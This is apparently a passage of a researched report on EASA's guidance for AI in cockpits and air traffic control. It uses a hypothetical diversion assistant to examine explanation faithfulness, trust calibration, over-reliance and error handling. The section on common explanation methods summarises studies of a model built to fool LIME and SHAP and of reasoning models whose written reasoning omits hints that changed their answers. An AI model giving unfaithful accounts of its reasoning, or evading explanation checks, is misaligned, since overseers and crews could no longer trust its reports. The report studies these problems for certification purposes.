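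EXP-15 covers when to give explanations, and EXP-16 adds that users should be able to get an explanation, or more detail, on request. EASA's guidance is hard to apply to an emergency. It states that the more information concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the action, but also that users gain nothing from a real-time explanation when time is critical. Choosing an airport when there is smoke in the cabin is both tactical and urgent. Giving the crew the facts at once and the reasoning afterwards can reconcile the two statements, and the smoke message works roughly this way. A pilot who wonders about Shannon could still tap it and see "13 minutes longer".

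An AI can also do much of its explaining before anything goes wrong. One version of Zhang and colleagues' assistant showed possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and added recommendations in an emergency. Another version stayed off until the emergency. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with the first version decided 82 seconds faster on average. With eight pilots in each group, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.073), but the pilots' remarks support it. Several with the first version had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots with the second version had to check it first.

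### What crews learn before the flight

EASA calls knowledge from training "latent explainability". A pilot who has learned how the assistant works can fill in explanations that the display leaves out during the flight. For example, if the airline has set the assistant to prefer airports where it has engineers, a crew that knows this won't be surprised to see Shannon listed above Cork. EASA suggests telling users about such operator settings before they fly.

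Latent explainability makes a thirteen-word message acceptable, but pilots have to recall the knowledge at the right moment. Zhang and colleagues told all their pilots that the assistant ignored anything missing from its table. In one scenario, Hamburg closed and the assistant recommended Hanover without accounting for the other aircraft heading there. Six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support. Other factors may have drawn them to Hanover, but a general warning in the briefing did not prompt most of them to ask what was missing. This is a good reason for the last line of the cruise message, which names the omissions where the crew will read them.

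*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of giving people this knowledge. Its 60 participants played a surveillance game in which a human and an AI agent each flew an aircraft over a map. The pair scored points for identifying targets and the weapons of hostile targets. Identifying weapons meant flying into range and risking damage. The agent's aircraft was tougher than the human's.

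The researchers split the participants into three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document on the agent's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses, in the style of a model card (a standard summary of a machine-learning model). Another had a practice round with the agent. The control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

| Group | Average score per round | Standard deviation | Correct answers on the agent's behaviour, out of 3 |
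|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Control | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

Average scores were nearly the same, and the difference in quiz results could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Tactics differed more clearly. In the early rounds, people who had read the document or practised were more willing to send the tougher agent after the weapons, while the control group moved towards this tactic later. The document also seems to have had a drawback, because its readers often left all the risk to the agent, which protected them from bad scores but kept them from the best ones. Eight of them reported needing a round or two before they could use what they had read. The practice group was more willing to experiment with the agent's automatic mode, but reported more effort and frustration.

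In interviews, 23 participants valued knowing how the agent made decisions, particularly how it chose targets and routes, because they could then predict what it would do. Thirteen valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses. Most found the two formulas behind its automatic mode too complex to be useful during play.

Bowers and colleagues' numbers don't transfer to airline crews, because the participants were students and university staff who played video games, and the agent followed hand-written rules. But their advice to combine documents, structured practice and free exploration seems sensible for the diversion assistant. A crew could read what the assistant favours and ignores, then spend a simulator session trying to make it recommend a poor airport. The training should also correct people's preconceptions. Among the participants who had read or practised, those with a background in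 AI did worse on the quiz than those without (1.45 against 2.11), perhaps because they expected the agent to behave like systems they already knew.

Latent knowledge can go out of date if the maker installs a retrained model, because a pilot who learned how the old model behaved would explain the new one's recommendations wrongly. An update that changes the rankings would therefore need a training notice, even if the display looks the same. Halldale reports that EASA's draft rules would not allow a certified system to keep learning during operation, so its behaviour should not drift between updates.

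### When the system is outside its limits

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the machine-learning part is specified to work. In development objective EXP-05, EASA asks for a monitor that compares the system's inputs with the ODD in both range and distribution. A 60-knot crosswind, for example, might be outside the range. Heavy snow at a Mediterranean airport in May might have every value within range but be so unlike the training data that the model's performance there is unknown. In other objectives, EASA asks for an indication of confidence in each output and a check that the confidence stays at the specified level.

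Under EXP-18 and EXP-19, training and instructions should include procedures for handling the monitors' outputs, and users should learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct them. These objectives address the European Cockpit Association's concern, quoted by Halldale, that an AI system at the edge of its ODD may stop answering or invent solutions without disclosing it.

For the diversion assistant, a useful alert would say what the crew can still rely on:

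> **No ranking: volcanic ash is outside the assistant's limits.** Runway and weather data still valid.

A crew that gets this message should go back to its charts, its own judgement and the airline's operations centre, and under EXP-18 it would have practised doing so. Low confidence calls for a different response. If the weather report from Shannon is 90 minutes old, the crew can ask for a new one. If the model rates Shannon and Cork almost equally because both are excellent, its confidence in the ranking is low, but the crew can pick either airport.

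A bare percentage would hide that difference and would also be hard to define. A confidence score is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the outputs marked 80 per cent turn out to be right. Zhang and colleagues point out that most diversion decisions have no inherent right or wrong answer, so there may be no right outputs to count. They also note that models can be wrong with high confidence. The applicant could instead give the uncertainty of a prediction that can later be checked, such as "landing fuel 4.1 tonnes, give or take 0.3".

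None of these monitors would have helped with Hanover, because the weather, runway and fuel data were all ordinary and the assistant had no traffic data. An applicant could write "no mass diversions" into the ODD, but the system would then need traffic data to detect a mass diversion. Alerts cover only departures from the conditions a designer thought to measure, so for everything else the crew depends on knowing what the system leaves out.

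### Whether the explanation is true

EXP-17 requires the applicant to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output that matters to the task. Validity is the only one of the five attributes for which EASA offers no means of compliance. Issue 02 does not explain the term in this passage either, and "validity" could mean at least two things.

The cruise message includes the line "Crosswind and runway length counted most." Shannon does have a long runway and a light crosswind, and a pilot would find these a convincing reason to go there, so the explanation is plausible. But if the model had learned to rank Shannon first whatever the wind, because most of the airline's past diversions went there, the line would be a false account of what the model computed. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects the computation.

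A crew could fly with the unfaithful version for years without harm. But on a day with a strong crosswind at Shannon, the model could recommend the airport as usual, and the software that writes the explanations could justify the choice with some other true fact. Pilots who had inferred from earlier messages that the assistant takes crosswind into account would have less reason to check the wind themselves.

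People can also form a plausible explanation on their own. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed controllers two experimental agents directing simulated traffic. One of them, Hawk, follows rules and never plans beyond its next instruction. Controllers could still look at its past instructions and judge whether they were consistent with a plan. A controller who concluded that Hawk had a plan would be wrong, even if that plan fit its behaviour.

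Hawk's display also shows how a faithful explanation can help. It was useful because it marked the aircraft that Hawk had actually treated as collision risks. In one case the controllers saw that Hawk was reacting to a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and could tell that the agent was being overcautious. The second agent, Falcon, optimises the plans of many aircraft together, and its fuller display was "a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. Neither agent was an opaque neural network, for which a faithful display is much harder to build.

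The Alicante assistant shows that faithfulness isn't enough either. A trained model estimates when each arriving aircraft will land, an optimiser works out the order, and separate hand-written rules produce the text. Venditti and colleagues chose the simplest wording, "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. The time comes straight from the optimiser, so the text is faithful to the optimiser's output. But if the trained model's estimate is wrong, the explanation repeats the error as an exact time, and the controller has to click further to see the data behind it.

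An applicant could test the validity of the diversion assistant's explanations by changing the inputs. If an explanation cites crosswind, the engineers increase the crosswind at Shannon, leave everything else alone and run the model again. Shannon's lead should shrink. If it stays first by the same margin across thousands of such cases, the explanation is wrong about the model. Weather factors change together, so an isolated change can produce a situation that never occurs, but the method would catch the model that always ranks Shannon first. Pilots can do a small version of this themselves. Some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' trial edited the assistant's criteria to see how the recommendations changed, which let them observe the system's response directly rather than rely on a description of it.

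### Common methods, and how faithful they are

EASA lists saliency maps and local approximations among the methods for making a model understandable to engineers, and lets applicants reuse such methods for explanations to end users. It says the list is illustrative and suited mainly to image-recognition models.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. In the simplest version, the software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. For a model that finds runways in camera images, an engineer would hope to see the runway's edges highlighted, and would worry if a nearby motorway was.

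A local approximation replaces a complicated model with a simple formula that behaves similarly near one particular case. For the diversion assistant, the software would:

1. create perhaps a thousand altered copies of the flight, with slightly different winds, fuel and runway lengths;
2. run the real model *f* on each copy and record Shannon's score;
3. fit a simple formula *g* = *b* + *w*₁ × crosswind + *w*₂ × runway length + …, choosing the weights that make the sum of *π* × (*f* − *g*)² as small as possible, where *π* is larger for copies that closely resemble the real flight;
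4. report the factors with the largest weights as the reasons.

Both methods can produce convincing results that have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned values in trained image models with random ones, which should drastically change a faithful map. Some methods passed this test, including the simple one described above, but others produced maps that barely changed, largely because they were tracing edges in the image. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) took advantage of how often the altered copies look unlike real data. They built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the copies, so the approximation attributed its decisions to harmless factors. An avionics company is unlikely to cheat in this way, but a model built without intent to deceive can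 also behave differently on unrealistic copies.

The same problem arises when a language model writes explanations in ordinary prose. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 brings language models into scope, and a maker might well want to use one to write the assistant's explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

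In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models, without planting hints, whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and argued fluently each time. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini to almost zero for the best model tested. These rates may not hold for the far stronger models released since. An applicant would still have to test a language model's stated reasons against its behaviour, as with the crosswind, before offering them as evidence of validity.

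### Mechanism or justification

Some critics reject explaining opaque models to people who make dangerous decisions. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Rudin would use a model that people can read directly, which often performs about as well when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful quantities. Fuel, wind and runway length are inputs of this kind. The European Cockpit Association, in Halldale, similarly calls systems whose processing nobody can understand or track unsuitable for safety-critical use.

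This is a strong argument for building the diversion assistant as a readable model if one works well enough. It would help engineers and certifiers a great deal and make EXP-17 much easier to meet, but it would probably help crews less. Zhang and colleagues' assistant was a weighted sum of scores that the researchers had tuned by hand, with no machine learning. They still considered it hard to see exactly why it recommended one airport over another, because there were so many criteria. Players of Bowers and colleagues' game could also read its formulas, but most had no use for them.

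The usual reply to Rudin is that crews need to know a system's justification and limits, but not its mechanism. A first officer who proposes Cork cites the time, the runway and the wind, which the captain can check, rather than describing what went on in their brain. EASA wrote in 2026 that people need information on a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, but did not list its internal workings. The 17 pilots who asked what the assistant took into account wanted much the same kind of information.

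The players who valued knowing how the agent made decisions had a different task from the crew using the diversion assistant, which explains the apparent conflict between the findings. The agent in the game flew its own aircraft, so its partner had to predict its next move, whereas the diversion assistant only recommends, and its crew has to judge a proposal already on the screen. An applicant should therefore expect to explain more of the decision process at Level 2 than at Level 1B.

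If the reply is right, a cautious maker would drop statements about the model, such as "Crosswind and runway length counted most", from the cruise message unless tests had shown them to be faithful. The crew can't check such statements, whereas they can check "Shannon: crosswind 11 knots, within limits" with the tower. The maker would keep the comparison with Cork and the list of omissions, since a recommended airport can meet every limit and still be the wrong choice.

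Justification alone would not reveal that a model always favours Shannon, because Shannon is easy to justify on most days. Engineers have to check for this bias before approval, and afterwards in the operational data that EASA's EXP-09 requires the applicant to make recordable.

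## Trust, over-reliance and human error

Engineers can look for a bias towards Shannon in months of recorded data, but a crew in flight has only one recommendation, a few minutes and an impression of how good the assistant usually is. Whether the crew checks the recommendation depends largely on that impression, which can be too favourable or not favourable enough. EASA warned other aviation authorities in 2026 that operators may over-trust or under-trust an AI system's outputs.

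### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the research on this subject builds on *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as an attitude, roughly a person's belief that something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving the autopilot on. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, because a pilot who doubts a system may still use it when there is no time for anything else. Trustworthiness is how competent and dependable the system actually is at the task.

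Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond to information about a model's limits, uses the field's terms for the two kinds of miscalibrated trust, misuse (over-reliance) and disuse (under-reliance).

Lee and See added two properties. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in what the system can do. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or situation rather than to the system as a whole. A captain with good specificity might always trust the diversion assistant's fuel estimates, but trust its ranking except when forty other aircraft are also diverting.

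Air traffic controllers already seem to trust their tools in this way. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers and their instructors, describes how controllers develop "trust contours" by learning from their own and each other's experience where a tool works and where it fails, and update them as they learn more. A questionnaire that asks a controller to rate a tool's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 would reduce this knowledge to a single number. Many studies use such questionnaires, which is a problem because a rating of 6 can only be judged good or bad by comparing it with the tool's performance.

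### Counting right and wrong acceptances

The alternative is to measure behaviour. In a typical test, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers vary how trustworthy an AI tool is and measure how far people rely on it. The simplest informative version measures how often people accept the AI's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. The first figure should be high and the second low. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which only the second figure measures.

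Suppose the diversion assistant recommends a good airport in 80 of 100 difficult diversions and a poor one in 20. A crew that rejects a good recommendation finds another good airport half the time. A crew that rejects a poor one finds a good airport three times in four. These invented numbers give the following results for a crew that checks carefully and a crew that trusts the assistant more:

| Out of 100 diversions | Careful crew | Trusting crew |
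|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Poor recommendations accepted, of 20 | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) |
| Good airport found after rejecting a good recommendation | 4 | 2 |
| Good airport found after rejecting a poor recommendation | 12 | 3 |
| **Landings at a good airport** | **88** | **81** |

The trusting crew accepts 92 recommendations, compared with 76 for the careful crew, but has seven fewer good landings. It does barely better than a crew that always follows the assistant, which would have 80 good landings.

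In general, if *p* is the share of good recommendations, *a* and *b* are the acceptance rates for good and poor ones, and *h* and *k* are the crew's chances of finding a good airport after rejecting each kind, the joint success rate is

*S* = *p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*k*.

Higher trust raises both *a* and *b*, so its effect depends on *p*. With the numbers above, the two crews do equally well when the assistant is right about 95 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the trusting crew does better, with about 97 good landings against 95. An airline might reasonably prefer trusting crews at that point, but these averages do not show how serious the errors are. A trusting crew accepts a few more poor recommendations, and one of those could lead to an accident.

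The formula also shows that matching overall reliance to the assistant's reliability is not enough. A crew that accepted 80 per cent of recommendations at random would achieve an exact match, but would land well only 75 times, fewer than if it always obeyed. Calibration is useful only if it holds case by case, which is what Lee and See meant by resolution.

Too little trust also reduces the number of landings. A crew that rejected half the good recommendations out of wariness would make about 74 landings, even if it accepted only one poor recommendation in ten. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, possibly because they expect it to be perfect and so give a single error a lot of weight. The same paper cites a threshold of roughly 70 to 75 per cent reliability, below which people with an aid may do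 worse than people without one.

Agreement with a correct recommendation is weak evidence of reliance, because the person might have made the same choice alone. In the trial of a diversion assistant by Zhang and colleagues, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle in the first scenario. This was the assistant's top option, but pilots without AI chose it too. In the second, almost all the pilots without AI chose Casablanca, which was also the assistant's top option.

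Only the Hanover scenario separated the groups. One of eight pilots chose Hanover without AI, six of eight did with recommendations alone, and three and four of eight did in the two groups with continuous hints. Compared with the group without AI, a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which Zhang and colleagues used for over-reliance, gives p-values of about 0.02 for the recommendations-only group and 0.28 and 0.14 for the other two. A strict correction for three comparisons would push the lowest p-value slightly above the usual threshold. The result is suggestive and, unusually, comes from professional pilots. But to measure over-reliance properly, an applicant would need many more occasions on which the assistant is wrong.

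### What EASA says about trust

In a preliminary note on trust in Issue 02, EASA describes explanation as one of several factors in users' trust in a system. It accepts that not every explanation will increase trust, and a warning that the system is malfunctioning should reduce it. Other factors include the user's beliefs and past exposure, the system's maturity and predictability, assurance of its reliability, and the quality of the interaction. Poor interaction may even lead a user to turn the system off.

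Most of these factors raise or lower trust without making it more accurate. For example, repeated good outcomes are evidence of reliability and should raise trust, but they can raise it so far that the user stops checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that deliberately used this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

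| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points among the most experienced participants. The simulated AI was wrong 12 times in 40, and an approved avionics system should be wrong far less often. Rarer errors, however, aren't necessarily easier to catch, since a pilot who has seen 500 good recommendations has even less reason to examine the next one.

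Some of EASA's objectives bear on trust calibration, including EXP-12 and those on confidence and operating limits. Under HF-15, a system that speaks natural language should give information about its capabilities and limitations, because a human-like voice can produce "erroneous optimistic confidence". This is the closest EASA comes to naming miscalibrated trust as a design problem, but HF-15 applies only to speech. A diversion assistant that writes fluent paragraphs could raise the same false expectations without being covered. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

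No explainability or human-factors objective in Issue 02 requires an applicant to show that users' reliance is calibrated, or to report how often users accept wrong outputs. The ethics assessment adapts a European checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, whose original version includes questions for developers about whether users might over-rely on a system and whether there are procedures to prevent it. An applicant could answer these with a training course and a paragraph in the manual.

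The newer drafts don't appear to fill the gap. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post on NPA 2025-07, lists explainability, shared awareness, task allocation and error management under the draft's human-centred specification, DS.AI.170, but doesn't mention calibration. EASA's own slides from November 2025 include draft wording saying that a Level 2 system should carry no risk of creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating the user. A crew can over-rely on a system that does none of these things, so that wording would miss most cases. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* mentions no calibration requirement in the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03 either. Blog posts can omit things, and the final texts may differ.

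Omitting automation bias from the final rules would be awkward, since EASA wrote the NPA in response to the AI Act, which names it in Article 14. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, similarly told Halldale that AI systems must be transparent and explainable enough "to enable calibrated reliability".

### Would the over-reliant user be told least?

EASA's EXP-13 lets users who trust the assistant receive less detail, so the crews who most need reasons to doubt it could get the fewest.

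EASA could give two answers, but neither is very reassuring. It could say that "general trust" refers to pilots as a group when the system is designed, so that no display would shrink because one captain has grown complacent. But a long run of good recommendations raises the whole group's trust. It could add that EXP-16 lets anyone ask for more, but a pilot who sees nothing wrong has no reason to ask. Customisation under EXP-14 could make the problem worse, since trusting pilots are the most likely to choose the shortest setting.

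The objection is right about the direction of the rule. But it assumes that a longer explanation would have made the overconfident crew more careful, and much of the evidence suggests otherwise.

### What explanations and confidence displays do to reliance

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone. Combinations tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. Adding explanations or confidence scores made no reliable difference. AI has since become much stronger, so there are now more tasks where the human's contribution can lower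 the result.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reports an experiment from that period that shows why explanations can fail to help. Participants worked with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, so both *a* and *b* in the formula above rose.

Ternus (2024) tested an advisory system with two groups of pilots, one of which received more explanatory detail. The groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy they found the system, but in the second session the group with more detail felt more strongly that it had enough information to trust the system adequately. Ratings can't show whether these pilots were better informed or only felt that they were.

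A confidence display helped pilots in at least one flight simulator study. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied a neural-network aid that advised pilots on ice building up on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more willing to reverse an initial response that wasn't working.

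Those pilots got a second source of evidence within seconds by watching the aircraft respond. A crew that diverts to Shannon gets almost no feedback on whether Cork would have been better. The experiment is therefore stronger support for displaying confidence in the fuel estimate than in the ranking of airports.

More recent work gives little reason to expect that people will calibrate their trust themselves. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made 62.5 per cent of diagnoses correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong. Their average confidence was higher with the AI switched on (1.33 against 1.09, narrowly missing the usual standard of significance at p = 0.058), but it did not vary with whether the AI was right. A crew that responded the same way would feel more confident with the AI even when its suggestions were wrong.

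A more ambitious idea is to measure trust during use and correct it. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that estimates how far a user trusts an AI and how far the AI deserves it, and issues a prompt when the two diverge. A fixed warning left the user's estimated trust unchanged on 21 of 26 steps where it was too high, and on 26 of 38 where it was too low. The estimate of how much trust the AI deserved was also unreliable, because it started from a benchmark of general capability rather than performance on the task. The testbed therefore classed all 15 sessions as under-trusting before the user and the AI had interacted, and a cockpit system built the same way would begin by prompting pilots to trust it more.

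Results may also differ between systems. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which uses a simulated aid for avoiding collisions at sea, draws on a model in which four factors influence reliance: the aid's transparency, its reliability, the difficulty of the problem, and whether the aid only diagnoses the situation or also advises what to do. An explanation that works for a traffic display might therefore help little with a diversion assistant, which gives advice on a harder problem.

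For air traffic control, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) places much of the explanation in training. Controllers can replay a conflict step by step and see how the agent classified it, which strategy it chose from a ranked list and how the plan changed. The paper treats this detail as essential for validation and building trust, but as an unnecessary burden in routine work. This use of replay fits how British controllers learn where their tools fail. The controllers who diagnosed Hawk's caution for Procter and colleagues did something similar, although they did so in think-aloud sessions that did not measure whether reliance changed.

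For the diversion assistant, this suggests a fairly modest programme. In training, the airline would show crews a set of past recommendations, including the bad ones, ask them to choose an airport before revealing the outcome, and count both kinds of acceptance. This would give it the two figures that EASA doesn't ask for.

### Five kinds of error

EASA expects AI to introduce new errors, and lists over-reliance first among their sources. As systems become more dependable, users will rely on them without fully understanding how they fail. EASA then discusses five classical types of human error. The examples below involve an airliner with a diversion assistant, which in some cases also loads routes or shares tasks.

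| Error | How AI could contribute, according to EASA | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The user accepts an output without evaluating it | The crew accepts Hanover and never asks how many other aircraft are going there |
| Omission | The user thinks the AI has a task that belongs to the user | The captain assumes the system has told air traffic control about the diversion, but the radio is the captain's job |
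| Slip | The user has more outputs to acknowledge and approve, and so more chances to do it wrongly | The first officer means to silence an alert and presses "accept route" |
| Lapse | The user forgets to consult information, believing the AI "has it covered" | A pilot forgets to read the notices about a closed taxiway, which the assistant usually displays |
| Mistake | The user misinterprets or misapplies the AI's solution | A pilot reads "4.1 tonnes on landing" as excluding the final reserve and plans a second approach on fuel that isn't there |

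The list mixes two classifications. Commission and omission describe what a person did or failed to do, whereas slips, lapses and mistakes describe how the person's thinking or action went wrong. The captain who never told air traffic control made an omission, perhaps because of a lapse or a mistaken belief about who had the radio. An applicant who counts errors in a simulator should record both the type of error and its cause, because a reminder helps with a lapse, while a clearer display of who has which task helps with a mistaken belief.

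EASA also defines errors of omission more narrowly than usual. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* gives the standard account from research on automation bias, in which a person fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. For example, a crew used to the assistant's alerts may stop comparing the fuel gauges with the flight plan. If the assistant has no sensor for a slow fuel leak, the crew can then miss the leak because no alert came, even though nobody has misunderstood the allocation of tasks. An applicant working only from EASA's wording could test the radio case thoroughly and never test this one.

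EASA expects commission errors to become increasingly likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and then 2B. Skill-based slips also matter more. Existing cockpit rules largely leave them out, on the assumption that a trained pilot can operate the controls, but a pilot who approves dozens of AI actions per flight will sooner or later approve one by accident.

### Human-AI resource management

Airlines have long trained pilots in crew resource management, which means using all available people, procedures and equipment to fly safely, through good communication, teamwork and decisions. By analogy, EASA proposes "human-AI resource management". The applicant should minimise errors caused by the system's design (HF-26) and errors in human-AI resource management (HF-27).

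For HF-26 the anticipated means of compliance is mostly good interface practice. A team that includes data scientists, domain experts, ethicists and user-experience designers should find out what users need, keep layouts and terms consistent, give feedback on every input, and test with as wide a range of users as possible. HF-27 is more particular to AI. EASA names six ways in which a human-AI team could go wrong:

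- one side doesn't follow the task allocation pattern
- teamwork breaks down, for example through poor communication or lack of trust
- cross-checks are missing or wrong
- human and system misunderstand each other's messages
- the system's picture of the situation doesn't match the user's
- it is unclear who has the authority to decide

Where an AI replaces a person in cross-checks, EASA's standard is that the revised procedures should be at least as effective as those of two humans. An applicant could test this by planting the same errors, such as a wrong altitude or a poor choice of airport, with a human-AI team and with two humans, then comparing how many each team misses. Two humans are a demanding baseline in some respects but a lenient one in others. For example, a junior first officer may hesitate to contradict a captain, which an AI need not do.

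The remaining guidance is less detailed. EASA lists "lack of trust" as one of the causes of a breakdown but omits too much trust, although over-reliance comes first in its list of error sources three pages earlier. EASA's only point about authority is that a Level 2B system can argue for its preferred outcome. The advice on avoiding a breakdown refers the applicant to HF-25, which concerns switching between speech, screen and other channels. This reference looks like a leftover from an earlier numbering and was probably meant to be to HF-26, which covers the user-centred design process.

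### Catching errors before they matter

The next three objectives assume that errors will happen anyway. Under HF-28, the system should tolerate them and keep working as intended. Under HF-29, it should be possible to detect them, and under HF-30, the system should notify the user efficiently when it detects one.

If a pilot types 41 tonnes of fuel instead of 4.1, comparing the entry with the fuel gauges would catch the error, but EASA's example of validation, checking that the entry is a number, would not. EASA also suggests that the system read the input back before acting on it, offer a corrected value, and watch for missing actions. For example, the system can point out that nobody has changed the radio frequency after an aircraft enters a new area of airspace. The system should log users' errors so that the maker can find the common ones and improve the design.

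These measures suit slips and lapses. They are much less effective against over-reliance, because a pilot who accepts a bad recommendation makes a valid input, in the right format, at the expected moment and consistent with what the assistant computed. If the assistant could detect that accepting Hanover was an error, it would not have recommended it. The check has to come from another source, such as the other pilot, the airline's operations centre, or separate software with different data. HF-29 allows the applicant to provide such a check but does not require it to be independent.

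### When the system fails

EASA's objectives on failure have a similar limit. Under HF-31, the system should diagnose a failure and tell the user what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. Under HF-32, it should propose a solution, such as a backup system, a manual procedure or another source of information. Under HF-33, it should help carry out the solution once the user confirms it, and under HF-34, it should tell the user that it keeps a log of failures.

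If the diversion assistant lost its weather data in the middle of the Atlantic, a message that met HF-31 and HF-32 could be short:

> **Assistant unavailable since 14:10: no weather data.** Do not use the last ranking. Use the company diversion chart or call operations.

Some of the anticipated means of compliance, such as telling users when the maker expects to restore the system and where to seek support, seem to be written for office software. A maintenance engineer might want both pieces of information, but a crew two hours from land needs to know only whether the assistant will be working again before they have to choose an airport.

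A harder problem is that the component diagnosing a failure may itself have failed. A learned model that misreads its inputs could also misdiagnose why, confidently propose a remedy and, under HF-33, carry it out as soon as a trusting pilot confirms. For HF-31, the applicant would be wise to use conventional monitoring software outside the AI constituent. EASA's separate guidance on risk mitigation already mentions monitoring an AI's output in real time and falling back on a traditional system, though as an extra measure for risks that remain after explanation and assurance rather than as a way to meet HF-31.

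Even with an accurate failure message, a crew that has depended on the assistant for years must plan a diversion by hand, possibly for the first time in months and probably after something else has already gone wrong. Respondents to EASA's survey worried about loss of skill, which an airline can reduce by having crews fly some simulator diversions with the assistant switched off. These sessions would also show how far the crews had come to rely on it.

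## Shared situation awareness and disagreement between human and AI

A working AI assistant whose account of the situation differs from the crew's is harder to deal with than one that has failed, because either the assistant or the crew could be wrong. After a failure, the crew at least knows that it has to decide alone. EASA's teaming objectives HF-01 to HF-03 concern how the human and the system form and share a picture of the situation, and HF-05 to HF-08 concern what the system should do when it calculates that the human's plan is bad.

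EASA wrote these objectives for collaboration (Level 2B), with a broad support system in mind. A virtual co-pilot would have to meet them, but a diversion assistant that only ranks airports would not.

### Awareness and representation

The most common definition of situation awareness, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: a person's perception of what is happening, comprehension of what it means and projection of what will happen next. A pilot on approach perceives that the speed has dropped, comprehends that it is now too low for the flap setting, and projects that the aircraft will get close to a stall without more thrust.

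Automation can weaken all three. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people monitoring an automated system are often slow to notice that they need to step in, and then need more time to work out what the system is doing.

EASA calls the machine's counterpart to human situation awareness "situation representation", to avoid personifying AI. The term means the data a system holds on its surroundings, its own state and the end user's state, together with the processing that lets it extrapolate into the near future. The guidance is inconsistent, however, and a page later refers to the system modifying "its individual situation awareness".

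EASA defines shared situation awareness broadly, as a collective understanding that human and system reach by exchanging and interpreting information. Researchers tend to define it more narrowly. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, limits it to the elements that several team members need for coordination. For example, a pilot and a virtual co-pilot both need to know the cleared altitude and the state of the runway, but the pilot does not need most of the engine temperatures. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues also describe distributed awareness, in which each member knows a different part of the situation and contributes that knowledge when needed.

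### What HF-01 to HF-03 require

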